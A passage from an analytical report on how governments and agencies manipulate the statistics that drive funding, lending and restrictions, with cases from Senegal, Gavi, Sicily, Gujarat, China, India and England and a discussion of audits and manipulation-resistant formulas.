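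The timing of the difference is better evidence. It was larger in years of low growth and before elections, when a government has more reason to exaggerate. An approaching election doesn't reduce the light an economy gives off per unit of output. The components of GDP also suggest manipulation. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martínez said that autocracies seem to leave their trade figures alone, which other countries can check against their own records, and to inflate public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't check.

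Martínez used democracies as the benchmark for honest reporting, so his 35 per cent estimate measures only the difference between regimes. If democracies also exaggerate, autocracies exaggerate by more than 35 per cent. The estimate is also an average, so dividing China's reported growth by 1.35 would not reliably give its true growth. Some autocracies may report honestly while others inflate their figures far more. The average also does not show whether the statistics office inflated the figures or received them already inflated from provincial officials whose careers depended on growth.

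### When it pays to look poor

A government can also gain by reporting too little income. The World Bank's International Development Association lends to poor countries on very favourable terms, and it helps decide which countries qualify by using a threshold of national income per head, set at 1,335 dollars for the financial year 2025. The Bank also considers whether a country could borrow elsewhere, so crossing the threshold does not end the loans at once. This makes the rule less automatic than the one in an Argentine bond.

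A country with a true income of 1,360 dollars a head would need to report about 2 per cent less to stay below that line. It could understate its total income or overstate its population, as some Spanish town halls did for a different reason. It could also keep an old base year. When Ghana updated its base year in 2010, its measured GDP rose by about 60 per cent. A government that delayed such an update could make its country look poorer without reporting any false figures.

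In *Does it pay to be poor?*, Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017) tested for systematic under-reporting of national income and found no evidence of it in the World Bank's current public data. They concluded that later revisions had largely, and perhaps entirely, removed any bias that the pursuit of aid might have introduced into the first releases.

This is reassuring for researchers who use the revised figures, but much less so for the Bank, which has to decide on this year's loans with this year's estimates. A test of revised data can't rule out that a country reported 1,320 dollars at the time, received a cheap loan, and later had the figure revised to 1,370.

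Martínez's results contain a hint that the threshold does affect reporting. The gap between autocracies' reported GDP and their night-time lights was larger after they became ineligible for foreign aid. These governments may have held back from exaggerating while a high income figure could disqualify them from cheap loans, and stopped holding back once they were ineligible. This is compatible with finding no under-reporting, because a government that would otherwise exaggerate can respond to the threshold by reporting accurately. It also means that researchers cannot assume they know whether a false national income figure is too high or too low.

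### Senegal's hidden debt

Debt figures feed into lending decisions too, and governments are usually tempted to understate them. Greece joined the euro based on deficit figures that were later revised to above the permitted 3 per cent of GDP. In October 2009 a newly elected Greek government raised the estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7 to about 12.5 per cent, and the final figure was even higher.

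In September 2024 Senegal's new government announced that its predecessor had understated the country's debt and deficits. The Court of Auditors reported in February 2025 that public debt at the end of 2023 was 99.7 per cent of GDP, compared with the 74.4 per cent the previous government had reported, and that the 2023 deficit was 12.3 per cent of GDP, compared with the reported 4.9 per cent. The missing debt included bank loans that officials had arranged outside the budget. Leaving existing loans out of the total is selective counting, but a government that certifies such a total to a lender also makes a false statement.

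The IMF and the World Bank use a common set of rules to assess the debt of low-income countries. Their staff project several debt ratios and compare them with limits that depend on how much debt the country can bear. The limit for total public debt is 35, 55 or 70 per cent of GDP, counting cheap loans at less than their face value. Exceeding a limit pushes the country towards a higher risk rating, although staff can depart from the mechanical result if they explain why. The rating then influences how much a government may borrow under an IMF programme and whether the World Bank offers it loans or grants.

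In 2023 the two institutions rated Senegal at moderate risk, and the IMF approved a programme of about 1.8 billion dollars. Both decisions rested on the false figures. Staff could override the formula, but this was of little use when the loans were missing from their data. The lending banks' books could have served as a check, much as trading partners' records do for exports.

After the disclosure the IMF froze the programme. It later estimated that debt, including that of state-owned companies, had reached 132 per cent of GDP by the end of 2024. In November 2025 an IMF mission left Dakar without agreeing on a new programme.

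Former president Macky Sall has rejected the accusations. His successors had a political reason to blame him, and a new government that expects hard years may want its starting point to look as bad as possible. But because of the disclosure, this government lost access to IMF money and had to borrow at higher interest rates. The Court of Auditors, which is separate from the government, reached its figures by examining the accounts.

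## When agencies falsify, when they reshape, and what automation adds

Senegal's lenders relied on debt totals the borrower had compiled. Gavi, an international alliance that helps poor countries pay for vaccines, took a similar risk in the 2000s by rewarding governments according to their own vaccination counts. In Sicily during the COVID-19 pandemic, a decision rule became more automatic when officials were allegedly already altering the figures. The Gavi and Sicily cases help separate the effect of knowing a rule from the effect of automating it.

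### Twenty dollars for each extra child

Gavi paid governments 20 dollars for each additional child they reported as having had three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Household surveys, which ask mothers about their children's vaccinations, provide an independent check on these reports. Stephen Lim and colleagues at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation compared the two sources for 193 countries. According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), official coverage rose from 81 to 90 per cent after Gavi's launch in 1999, while coverage in the surveys rose only from 69 to 74 per cent.

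The gap therefore widened from 12 to 16 percentage points. Most of it existed before Gavi had paid anybody, and these worldwide figures include countries that never joined the scheme. The results for the countries that did join are better evidence. HealthDay's *Independent audit of global child immunizations urged* reports that they claimed nearly 14 million additional vaccinated children, while the surveys implied 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, but would have paid about $150 million based on the survey figures. The Kenyan newspaper Nation reports that the study found over-reporting in two-thirds of the countries in the scheme.

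Surveys can also be wrong. The Center for Global Development's *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008) points out that mothers can misreport vaccinations and that surveys may often understate coverage. In its reply to the study, Gavi noted that the World Health Organization and UNICEF stood by their own estimates, which draw on official reports, surveys and vaccine supply data. David Bishai of Johns Hopkins University called the results "suggestive, but not conclusive" in a commentary published with the study. A constant error in the surveys could explain a gap of 12 points, but not why the gap grew.

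Some of the gap may also come from miscounting the children who should be vaccinated. If clinics give 900 third doses in a district that officials believe has 1,000 infants, official coverage is 90 per cent. If the district has 1,200 infants, true coverage is 75 per cent. An error like this makes a government look better but earns it no money, because Gavi based its payments on the number of children vaccinated rather than on coverage.

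According to the Center for Global Development, Sandefur and Glassman then estimated that the payment scheme led to a 5 per cent overestimate of coverage across 41 African countries. Gavi paid for improvement, so even an overestimate that looks minor beside Lim's result can greatly inflate the gain it rewards. Suppose a country honestly reports 60 per cent coverage, then raises it to 66 per cent and overstates the new figure by 5 per cent. It reports 69.3 per cent, so a gain of 6 points appears as 9.3, an overstatement of 55 per cent.

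*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) treats the vaccination figures as a case of governments misreporting to donors, in contrast to primary schooling, where schools misled the government. Sandefur and Glassman had reported in an earlier version that official enrolment moved away from survey estimates after grants per pupil replaced school fees. Neither comparison identifies who added the extra children, or whether anyone did so deliberately. Gavi's scheme was defunct by 2014, according to *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Fan and McQueston, 2014).

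### Sicily's infection figures

During the pandemic, Italy's regions sent their case and test counts to the national health institute, and the government used the institute's weekly monitoring to decide how strict each region's restrictions should be. In March 2021 police placed three people under house arrest, including the head of the Sicilian department that supplied the data. TP24 (2021) reported that the investigation had begun with false data from a single laboratory. Investigators alleged that officials had altered case and test counts to keep Sicily from becoming a "red zone", the strictest category. Il Globo's *Sicily health chief resigns over accusations of tampering with COVID-19 data* reported about 40 alleged forgeries since November 2020.

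Much of the alleged manipulation concerned dates. AP's *Sicily official resigns amid probe of virus data* reports that prosecutors said officials had spread cases and deaths over several days to avoid sudden peaks. Siracusa Oggi's *Inchiesta sui dati covid in Sicilia, nelle intercettazioni spunta anche Siracusa* describes wiretapped conversations about data "da spalmare" (to be spread out) and about test results still to be "recovered", probably positives the region had not reported. Ruggero Razza, the region's health minister, resigned but denied providing false data. He said Sicily had reported every case and death and had often imposed stricter measures than Rome required.

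His defence and part of the allegation could both be true, since officials can report every case but report some late. Late reporting matters less under a weekly measure than under a daily one. A region automatically became a red zone if it had more than 250 new cases per 100,000 residents in a week, or about 12,000 cases in Sicily. A delay lowers that total only if it moves a case into the following week, so reporting a Monday case on Thursday doesn't change it.

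Italy introduced the automatic threshold in mid-March 2021, about two weeks before the arrests. Until then, experts had weighed some twenty indicators, and the national health minister signed the order that set each region's colour. If the allegations are true, the officials began altering figures while people still made these decisions and no single number determined the outcome.

The charges were forgery and making false statements in official records, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Sicilia, arrestati dirigenti assessorato Sanità*. BlogSicilia reported that the courts later lifted the department head's house arrest and suspension. When Razza won a seat in the European Parliament in June 2024, the Italian press described him as committed for trial. Nobody is known to have been convicted.

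### The cases compared

| Figure | Decision rule | How automatic | Did the agency know the formula? | Manipulation | Was intent proved? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty scores, Colombia | Insurance at 47 or below | Program | From 1997 | Falsification | Not in court, but obvious in a few towns | Bunching, surveys |
| Residents, Spain | Higher grant above 5,000 | Formula | Yes | Falsification, selective counting | Evidence of fraud in one city | Bunching, census, audit |
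| Population estimates, Brazil | Tax share by size bracket | Formula | Yes | Falsification | No | Bunching, census |
| Crimes, Washington | Chief's judgement of commanders | Target | There was none | Reclassification | Misconduct findings, no charges | File reviews, interviews |
| Crimes, England, to 2014 | Managers' targets | Target | There was none | Missing and wrongly cancelled records | In part | Police witnesses, audit |
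| Exam marks, New York | Diploma at 55 or 65 | Formula | Yes | Generous marking, some falsification | No | Bunching |
| Test answers, Chicago | Probation for schools, pupils held back | Formula | Yes | Falsification | Strong evidence in some classes | Answer patterns, retest |
| Teachers' grades, England, 2020 | Model assigns final grades | Program | Only in outline | Optimistic estimates | No | Comparison with earlier years |
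| Waiting lists, England, 2025–26 | £33 per clock stop, 18-week target | Formula and target | Yes | None proved | No | Unexplained removals in published totals |
| Waiting times, Phoenix | 14-day goal, bonuses | Target | Yes | Falsification, selective counting | Staff reported instructions | Patients' records |
| Liver scores, Germany | Rank on the waiting list | Formula | Yes | Falsification | Commission found signs of it, court acquitted | Suspicions, then inspections |
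| Heart treatments, United States | Rank on the waiting list | Formula with exceptions | Yes | Changed practice | No | Before-and-after comparison |
| Consumer prices, Argentina, from 2007 | Repayment of indexed bonds | Formula | Yes | Probably falsification | Not in court | Online prices |
| Public debt, Senegal | Risk rating for lenders | Formula with override | Yes | Selective counting, false statements | Disputed | New government, audit |
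| Vaccinated children, Gavi countries | $20 per additional child | Formula | Yes | Unclear | No | Surveys |
| COVID-19 cases, Sicily | Regional restrictions | Officials, then a threshold | From March 2021 | Alleged falsification, shifted dates | No known conviction | Laboratory data, wiretaps |

Officials can manipulate statistics without a known threshold, as Washington's commanders did, but a threshold gives them an exact target. Colombia's officials could stop at 47 once they had the weights, whereas a commander who wants the total to fall never knows when it has fallen far enough.

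In the table, falsification is most common where the decisive entry describes something only insiders saw. An allocation office in another country could not tell whether a liver patient had been on dialysis, and only the clerk in Phoenix heard which date a veteran had asked for. Weak checks made false entries low-risk. In Spain, over-reporting almost vanished once enforcement improved.

The effect of controlling the records is harder to assess, because nearly every agency in the table had that control, leaving little to compare against. Brazil's mayors come closest to lacking it, but the central agency that made the estimates had a political stake of its own. One can conclude at most that taking the records away from the beneficiary does not help much if they go to somebody with another reason to alter them.

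Reclassification is more likely where the categories require judgement. An officer can defend recording an incident as "endangerment with a firearm", and a teacher can defend giving an essay one more point. In New York, the jumps at the pass marks were smaller on an exam that left no room for judgement, as one would expect if judgement makes reclassification easier to defend. Judgement also makes intent hard to prove, which may be part of why people reclassify. Selective counting is similarly easy to defend where an agency has to clean its records anyway, as hospitals do with waiting lists and town halls do with people who have moved away.

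An agency has more reason to change its practice when a rule rewards something it does and lying about it is difficult. German and American transplant doctors both had patients who might die waiting. Some German doctors reported dialysis they had not provided, while American doctors actually inserted more balloon pumps. The rules alone do not explain this contrast, because the two countries differ in many other ways and German doctors could also have ordered unnecessary dialysis. But making a false entry was easier than ordering unnecessary dialysis, and before 2012 German hospitals faced little risk of inspection.

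Spain and Belgium make a similar pair, since Spanish town halls inflated their registers while Belgian ones apparently attracted real residents. No case in the table follows the same agency as it moves from falsification to changed practice, so the cases don't establish that stricter checks cause that shift. In New York, stricter marking rules ended the manipulation, and the researchers detected nothing that had replaced it.

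### What automation adds

Manipulation can occur without automation. In Washington and Phoenix, people read the figures and acted on them, and the surgeon accused in Göttingen had faced similar allegations under rules that relied more on clinical judgement. Manipulation might still become more frequent or more harmful when a program replaces the people who read the figures.

Predictability is the best-documented effect, but it comes from knowing the rule. Colombia used a computer program from the start, yet the break at 47 appeared only after officials received the weights. A marker in New York needed only a conversion chart. If a clerk applies a published table without discretion, an agency can predict the result as well as if software applied it, and better than if the software were secret.

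The lack of a sceptical reader is closer to an effect of automation itself. Colombia's program accepted the families with a score of zero and the 45,000 interviews from a single day. Almost anyone reading those files would have questioned them, and all the files could have been read. If a household averages four and a half people and a reader spends five minutes on each file, the urban records for 18 million people would take about 333,000 hours. Spread over ten years and 785 municipalities, that is roughly a week's work per municipality per year. The reader would have had to come from outside the town hall.

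Human readers often miss manipulation too. New York's education officials were slow to act on the odd scores, and the lenders' power to override Senegal's risk rating was useless while the loans were hidden. People are much better at catching absurd records than records that somebody has made plausible.

One false figure can affect many decisions. Argentina's price index affected bond repayments and the estimate of real growth, and it now determines pension increases. A contract can tie decisions to a figure without a computer, but automatic links make the figure easy to reuse, and whoever reuses it may know nothing about how it was made.

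Feedback could do the most damage, but it has the least evidence behind it. Its effects on patrols and teacher ratings follow from how patrols are assigned and ratings are calculated, although nobody has traced these effects back to a deliberately altered figure. Feedback can also discourage manipulation, since commanders who underreport crime would lose patrols.

However, automated systems leave evidence. Researchers could rerun Colombia's formula to see where false information had entered, and Washington's records system logged every change to an offence's classification. By contrast, when a chief humiliates a commander at a briefing, investigators depend on what witnesses are willing to say.

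A sharp threshold also creates the bunching that reveals manipulation. If officials had judged Colombian families case by case, a dishonest town hall could have favoured its voters without producing an excess of scores at 47 or anywhere else. Manipulation is therefore more likely to be detected, and listed in a table like the one above, when the rules are automatic. The number of such cases is poor evidence that automatic rules cause more manipulation.

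### Undetected cases and studies that found little

The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of manipulation. Suppose 20 agencies falsify records and 100 change their practice. If investigators catch half of the first group and 2 per cent of the second, they will report ten cases of falsification and two of changed practice. Falsification will look more common, even though five times as many agencies changed their practice.

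Even falsification can go undetected if it is modest, as Jacob and Levitt found when they simulated teachers who corrected only a few answers. Researchers and journalists add to the distortion because they tend to look where somebody already has a suspicion. The table includes only cases where people looked and found something, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agencies manipulate their figures.

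Very few studies cover the moment when an agency learns a formula, and the main exception is in Colombia. Gavi's countries and American heart hospitals learned their formulas at the same time as they gained a reason to exploit them. A change after that point therefore can't show whether the money or priority would have had the same effect under a vaguer rule.

Some researchers have looked for manipulation and found little. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the English target that emergency departments should deal with nearly all patients within four hours. Waits fell sharply, and the study found no evidence that hospitals had gamed the target or neglected other work to meet it. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared waits for planned treatment in England with those in Scotland,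 which lacked the same targets. The English targets shortened waits without apparent harm to other care.

These results are evidence against the assumption that targets with penalties always corrupt the figures. But they do not rule out manipulation at individual hospitals, such as the nine waiting-list cases that the National Audit Office reported in 2001. Those cases were serious for the patients but far too few to offset a national improvement.

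The four-hour target also shows why an excess of cases next to a threshold needs careful interpretation. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye's *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018) found that unusually many patients left emergency departments just before the four-hour limit. Doctors had admitted more of them to hospital wards, some perhaps only to meet the target, which would be a change in practice. Yet the target shortened the affected patients' waits by an estimated 19 minutes, and their mortality fell by 14 per cent.

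## Audits, independent checks and automatic measurement

An audit discourages manipulation only if the expected loss from detection is larger than the gain. Let *g* be the gain, *p* the probability that somebody detects the manipulation, and *F* everything the agency then loses, including the gain itself. The condition is

*p* × *F* > *g*

Suppose a Spanish town earns an extra 85,000 euros a year by registering enough fictitious residents to pass 5,000. If the only penalty is repayment, *F* is also 85,000, and the condition fails whenever detection is less than certain, because a town that is caught ends up no worse off than if it had registered honestly. To deter the town, the government needs a fine of *g*(1 − *p*)/*p* on top of repayment.

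| Chance of detection | Fine needed on top of repayment |
|---|---|
| 50% | €85,000 |
| 20% | €340,000 |
| 5% | €1.6 million |
| 1% | €8.4 million |

If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the fine is nearly three times the town's whole annual grant, and it would ruin a town whose clerk had made an honest mistake. Spain's statistical office could not impose fines, but it removed the gain by correcting registers before the government used them.

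The chance of detection, *p*, also depends on what auditors can recognise. If they visit one town in five and spot half of the inflated registers they see, *p* is 10 per cent. If a town changes its practice instead of inflating its register, *p* may be close to zero however often auditors visit.

A random sample large enough to measure manipulation can still be far too small to deter it. If reviewers checked 1,000 of the roughly 986,000 clock stops for which English hospitals received £33 each, they would check about one in a thousand. The penalty for a single improper removal would have to exceed £32,000 for the expected penalty to outweigh the £33 payment. However, a hospital with 30,000 paid clock stops would have about 30 of them in the sample. If 5 per cent of its removals were improper, the reviewers would have a 79 per cent chance of drawing at least one. A small audit can therefore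 deter a hospital from removing patients improperly on a large scale, provided the hospital is penalised for what the reviewers find.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. Under the rules, an auditor could lose its licence for a false report and a factory could lose its electricity for exceeding the pollution limits, but the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and barely read them. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while measuring the pollution properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

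Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories over two years. For a random half of them,

- the researchers assigned the auditor at random,
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees,
- engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning, and
- in the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges'.

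Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, and that 73 per cent had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59 per cent of factories over the limit and only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent.

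Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit under the new rules. Better auditors therefore do not explain the improvement. This is strong evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on who chooses it, who pays it and who checks its work. The experiment can't separate the effects of those three, since every factory in the new system got all the changes at once.

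The bonus for accuracy would not have been enough on its own to make honest auditing more profitable than inventing results. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000, but doing the measurements cost about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them. An honest auditor in the top pay band therefore kept about 26,500 rupees, less than the 35,000 a dishonest auditor kept in the lowest band. Reported pollution still rose sharply when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though this part of the comparison was not randomised. Auditors probably also feared losing their place in the scheme or their licence.

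The factories responded too. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest ones, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities after more than 70 per cent of readings above ten times the limit, but after fewer than 10 per cent of those slightly over it. Accurate reports changed what factories did where a serious penalty was likely to follow. (The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for a good part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.)

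They estimated the extra cost at roughly 1,300 dollars per factory and the benefit, much more tentatively, at 7,300. They also warned that the colleges might start colluding with auditors if the system lasted longer than two years.

Gujarat's regulator approved randomly assigned auditors, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. National rules issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) now require random assignment and forbid auditors from having other contracts with the businesses they audit, but leave the audit fee and how auditors receive it to later guidelines. A factory has less influence over an auditor it cannot choose, but if it still pays the auditor directly, it can delay payment or offer more.

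### Automatic air monitors in China

Another approach is to remove the reporting agency from the measurement. Until about 2013, environmental bureaus in Chinese cities collected air pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which did not verify them. City leaders' promotions depended partly on those readings. The government then connected the monitoring stations to a network that transmitted readings directly to Beijing and published them every hour. Software raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent.

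Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from immediately before and after the switch to automatic monitoring at 654 stations in 123 Chinese cities. They looked mainly at PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average after the switch. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor the weather showed a similar change. The stations also kept the same instruments for PM10, so new equipment can't explain the jump.

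Cities could switch before their deadline, so some might have picked a season when cleaner air would hide the jump. In the cities that waited for the deadline, the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms. The jump varied widely between cities. Of the 74 with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 showed a clear increase, and under-reporting was generally worse in poorer and more polluted cities. The upgrade was expected to cost over 2 billion yuan in total, but most of that was for instruments to measure other pollutants.

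Automatic transmission protects a reading only after the instrument has taken it, so officials can still tamper with the air that reaches the instrument. Local officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an some stuffed cotton or gauze into them. The stations then accurately recorded air that was cleaner than the city's. RT Magazine's *Local monitoring stations under report air pollution in China* describes a study of five large cities between January 2015 and June 2017, which found that local stations tended to report less pollution than monitors at American diplomatic missions when the air was especially bad.

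In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private companies to run them. It chose and paid the companies itself, as the central fund had done in Gujarat, and gave each of them cities scattered across several provinces. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) finds that cities then began buying other services from the company that ran their stations. The study covers pairs of cities and companies that did business at some point between 2015 and 2018. In 2015 such a pair had a contract in 12.5 per cent of quarters. After the change, that share rose by 16.6 percentage points more for a city and its own monitoring company than for other pairs. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

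After a city signed such a contract, the pollution its stations reported fell, but satellite estimates did not. Local officials also punished fewer air pollution offences at factories within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues calculate that in these cities the contracts undid between 65 and 130 per cent of the improvement from the 2016 reform. The range is rough, because they did not observe anyone tampering with an instrument and the cities that signed contracts were more polluted to begin with. Collusion still explains these results better than any innocent account, because an ordinary purchase of equipment should not lower readings at stations the city no longer controls.

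The higher readings persisted for at least a year after the switch to automation, and nobody has shown that later evasion brought back the original 35 per cent gap, so this evidence does not show that automation failed. But the cities that had sent in false readings still wanted low ones, and central funding of the monitor did not stop them from paying it too.

### Computer-based tests in Indonesia and India

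Indonesia's national exam helped decide which school or university a pupil could enter next, and until 2016 pupils also had to pass it to graduate. A presentation by Berkhout, a researcher who studied the exam, describes pressure on schools to report that every pupil had passed. Starting in 2015, the government gradually moved the exam from paper to computers.

When schools switched from paper to computer exams, scores fell by half a standard deviation, according to *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations* (Swarnata, 2024). In a normal distribution, that is a drop from the median to about the 31st percentile. The fall was about the same in schools with and without a computer lab, which suggests that it wasn't due to pupils being unused to computers. It was larger in schools whose earlier answer patterns had looked suspicious. Schools that still used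 paper also cheated less if most others in their district had switched to computers, perhaps because answer keys had become harder to obtain or an unusually high score now stood out.

In junior secondary schools, scores recovered within two years of the change. Pupils may have started studying because they could no longer copy, in which case the reform improved learning as well as the accuracy of the scores. New ways of cheating would produce the same recovery, and only an independently supervised retest could distinguish between the two explanations.

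An experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh included such a retest. In February 2019 pupils in the fourth grade took the same tests in three subjects, on paper in 768 schools and on tablets in 1,694. *Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh, 2020) reports that the paper tests already had some safeguards, since neighbouring pupils could have different versions and markers outside the school graded them. However, school staff supervised the paper tests. A local education official brought the tablets to the school and took them away afterwards. On the tablets, pupils saw one question at a time, and teachers couldn't correct answers later.

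| | Paper tests | Tablet tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average score compared with a supervised retest in 117 schools | 16 to 20 percentage points too high | 2 to 4 points lower, mostly within the margin of error |
| Classrooms with suspicious answer patterns | 38–43% | 2–5% |

Together, the tablets and the visiting official removed almost all of the inflation. No school had one without the other, so their effects can't be separated. The experiment covered only one round of tests, which gave teachers no time to find ways around these checks. Official inspections seem to have been less useful. Schools that supervisors had visited more often had almost as much cheating as the others, although supervisors may have been visiting the schools they trusted least.

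Teachers had little at stake in these results. The same was true in Madhya Pradesh, another Indian state, where about seven million pupils a year took an official test that did not affect pay, promotion or whether a pupil moved up a grade. Singh had 283 schools retested on the same questions a month later. Pupils had officially answered 64 per cent of the maths questions correctly, but only 25 per cent under independent supervision. One teacher said that reporting a class's real grades would bring an official "with a stick" to ask why they were low.

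That is a serious problem for anyone hoping to prevent manipulation by keeping the stakes low. When two-fifths of classrooms look suspicious, auditors cannot realistically investigate them one by one, and it makes more sense to change how everyone takes the test.

### The limits of an independent benchmark

A benchmark that can detect manipulation in general may be useless for proving it at one agency. Satellites measure haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so their data track ground readings only loosely. Satellite data averaged over hundreds of stations can show that a sudden rise in reported pollution was not real, but they could hardly prove that one station was wrong on a particular day. Argentina's online price index had a similar weakness because it covered only supermarket goods.

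Precise checks are expensive because they need large samples. To check a district's claim that 80 per cent of its children have had a vaccine, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, a ministry has to survey about 250 randomly chosen families. A margin of 2.5 points requires about 1,000 families, or half a million interviews across 500 districts. National surveys are usually far smaller, so they can show that a country's figures are exaggerated but not which districts exaggerated them.

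A thorough check also takes time. Brazil's 1991 census exposed the inflated population estimates, but the overpayments continued for years. A check can prevent a wrong payment only if its results arrive before the decision or the government is willing to reopen the decision afterwards.

Some benchmarks depend on the data they are meant to check. Fisman and colleagues rejected one detailed set of satellite-based pollution estimates because its makers had combined satellite data with readings from the ground stations. If officials had lowered those readings, the estimates would have fallen too, and the two sources would have agreed.

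Once a benchmark has consequences, people also have a reason to manipulate it. Colombia's 1993 survey was a useful check on the poverty scores because no benefit depended on it. If the government had used the survey to award insurance, its answers would have become as unreliable as the ones they were checking. Governments can reduce this risk by choosing at the last minute which places to check, as the colleges in Gujarat did, and by checking the inspectors' work. *Empowering districts to improve administrative data quality in India*, by IDinsight, recommends that a second group re-examine some of the records that supervisors have verified, so that supervisors have less to gain by colluding with their staff. This advice is sensible, but IDinsight offers it as guidance for officials, not as an experimental result.

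### Removing "ghost patients"

A check can also make a figure wrong. Family doctors' practices in England get much of their funding according to the number of patients on their lists, so they lose money when the lists shrink, as Spain's town halls did. This is a good reason for a central body to remove patients who have moved away. NHS England has been removing patients who may have left the area, and nearly 830,000 had come off the lists by October 2026.

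Once a patient is flagged, the practice has three months to confirm the address. If it doesn't, the patient comes off the list. Pye reports that the Doctors' Association UK, a campaign group, wants NHS England to pause the programme until an independent review has assessed whether it is safe. Steve Taylor, who speaks for the association's family doctors, said that someone who had not used the NHS lately was not necessarily a ghost, and that vulnerable people who are hard to reach could lose their registration without knowing it. The association supports accurate lists, but it also worries about practices' finances, so it too has a stake in the outcome.

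The doctors' objection is stronger than it may look, because real patients greatly outnumber ghosts. Suppose a practice has 10,000 people on its list, of whom 300 have moved away. Someone writes to everyone on the list and removes those who do not answer. If 90 per cent of the ghosts and 3 per cent of the real patients fail to answer, the practice loses 270 ghosts and 291 real patients, so more than half of the removals are mistakes.

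NHS England does not write to everyone in this way, and a practice can keep a patient it knows on its list, so the error rate may be much lower. But even if only 2 per cent of the removals were wrong, more than 16,000 people would have lost their doctor, and some of them would find out when they fell ill. The total of 830,000 removals does not show how many were wrong. A better test would be to visit a random sample of the removed patients' last known addresses and count how many still live there.

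The NHS pays for ghost patients who stay on the list, while patients bear the consequences of being wrongly removed. An organisation that wants to save money will therefore notice ghost patients sooner than wrongful removals.

### Separating the figures from the people they judge

The best evidence for separation comes from schools. Central marking in New York ended the manipulation that remained after the ban on re-marking. In Madhya Pradesh, some grades within a school had several versions of the test and outside markers, while others had neither. Inflation in the grades with these safeguards was lower by half in maths and by three-quarters in Hindi. As in Andhra Pradesh, though, school staff still supervised the pupils, and a good deal of inflation remained.

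Having an outsider produce the figures works less well if the outsider has another reason to please somebody, as Brazil's statistical agency did, and China's monitoring companies did once the cities became their customers. Repeated outside audits, such as those of English police forces, can at least reveal the outsider's mistakes.

Staff who report manipulation could raise the chance of detection far more cheaply than extra auditors. Suppose a false figure needs the cooperation of five people, and each has a 10 per cent chance of telling someone outside. The chance that at least one of them will tell is 41 per cent, which few random audits could match. If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 2 per cent, the chance that anyone tells falls to under 10 per cent.

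Insiders can do a great deal to expose manipulation, as the constable who helped expose England's false crime figures did. The evidence that legal protection makes people more willing to speak is much weaker, because no experiment appears to have compared protected staff with unprotected staff. Legal protection also covers only some of what people fear. SMERU's *How Computers Helped Indonesia Move From a Cheating Culture* (2020) reports that parents in Indonesia called a mother a disgrace to the school after she revealed that her child's teacher had encouraged cheating in the national exam.

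## Decision rules that expect manipulation

Even with audits and automatic instruments, some false figures will reach the formula. A government can design the formula to allow for them, mainly by giving less weight to figures that are easy to fake. This can make payments more accurate on average, but it does not help every honest agency.

### A model of misreporting

Suppose a ministry wants to pay each agency in line with its true need, *t*. It sees only the agency's report, *x*, and pays *b* for each unit reported, plus or minus a fixed sum that is the same for everyone. The agency can inflate its report, but each further unit is harder to add than the last. If adding *a* units costs *a*²/2*g*, where *g* is the agency's ease of misreporting, the next unit costs *a*/*g*. The agency stops when that cost equals the *b* it would gain, so it adds *g* × *b* and reports

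*x* = *t* + *g* × *b*

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analysed a more general version of this model. In the simplest case, need and ease of misreporting are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The ministry sets the fixed sum so that it subtracts the average distortion. The expected squared error of a payment is then

(1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴

The first term is the error from giving the report too little weight, which leaves agencies in great need underpaid and the others overpaid. The second is the error from misreporting. It grows quickly as the weight rises, because agencies exaggerate more and the ministry pays more for each unit of exaggeration.

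| How the ministry chooses the weight | Weight *b* | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the reports and pays everyone the same | 0 | 1 |
| It fits the weight to honest data | 1 | 1 |
| It refits until behaviour settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| It commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Before any money depends on the reports, each unit reported corresponds to one unit of actual need, so an analyst recommends giving the reports a weight of 1 when setting payments. Once payments depend on the reports, agencies start to exaggerate, and the payments become no more accurate than if the ministry had ignored the reports.

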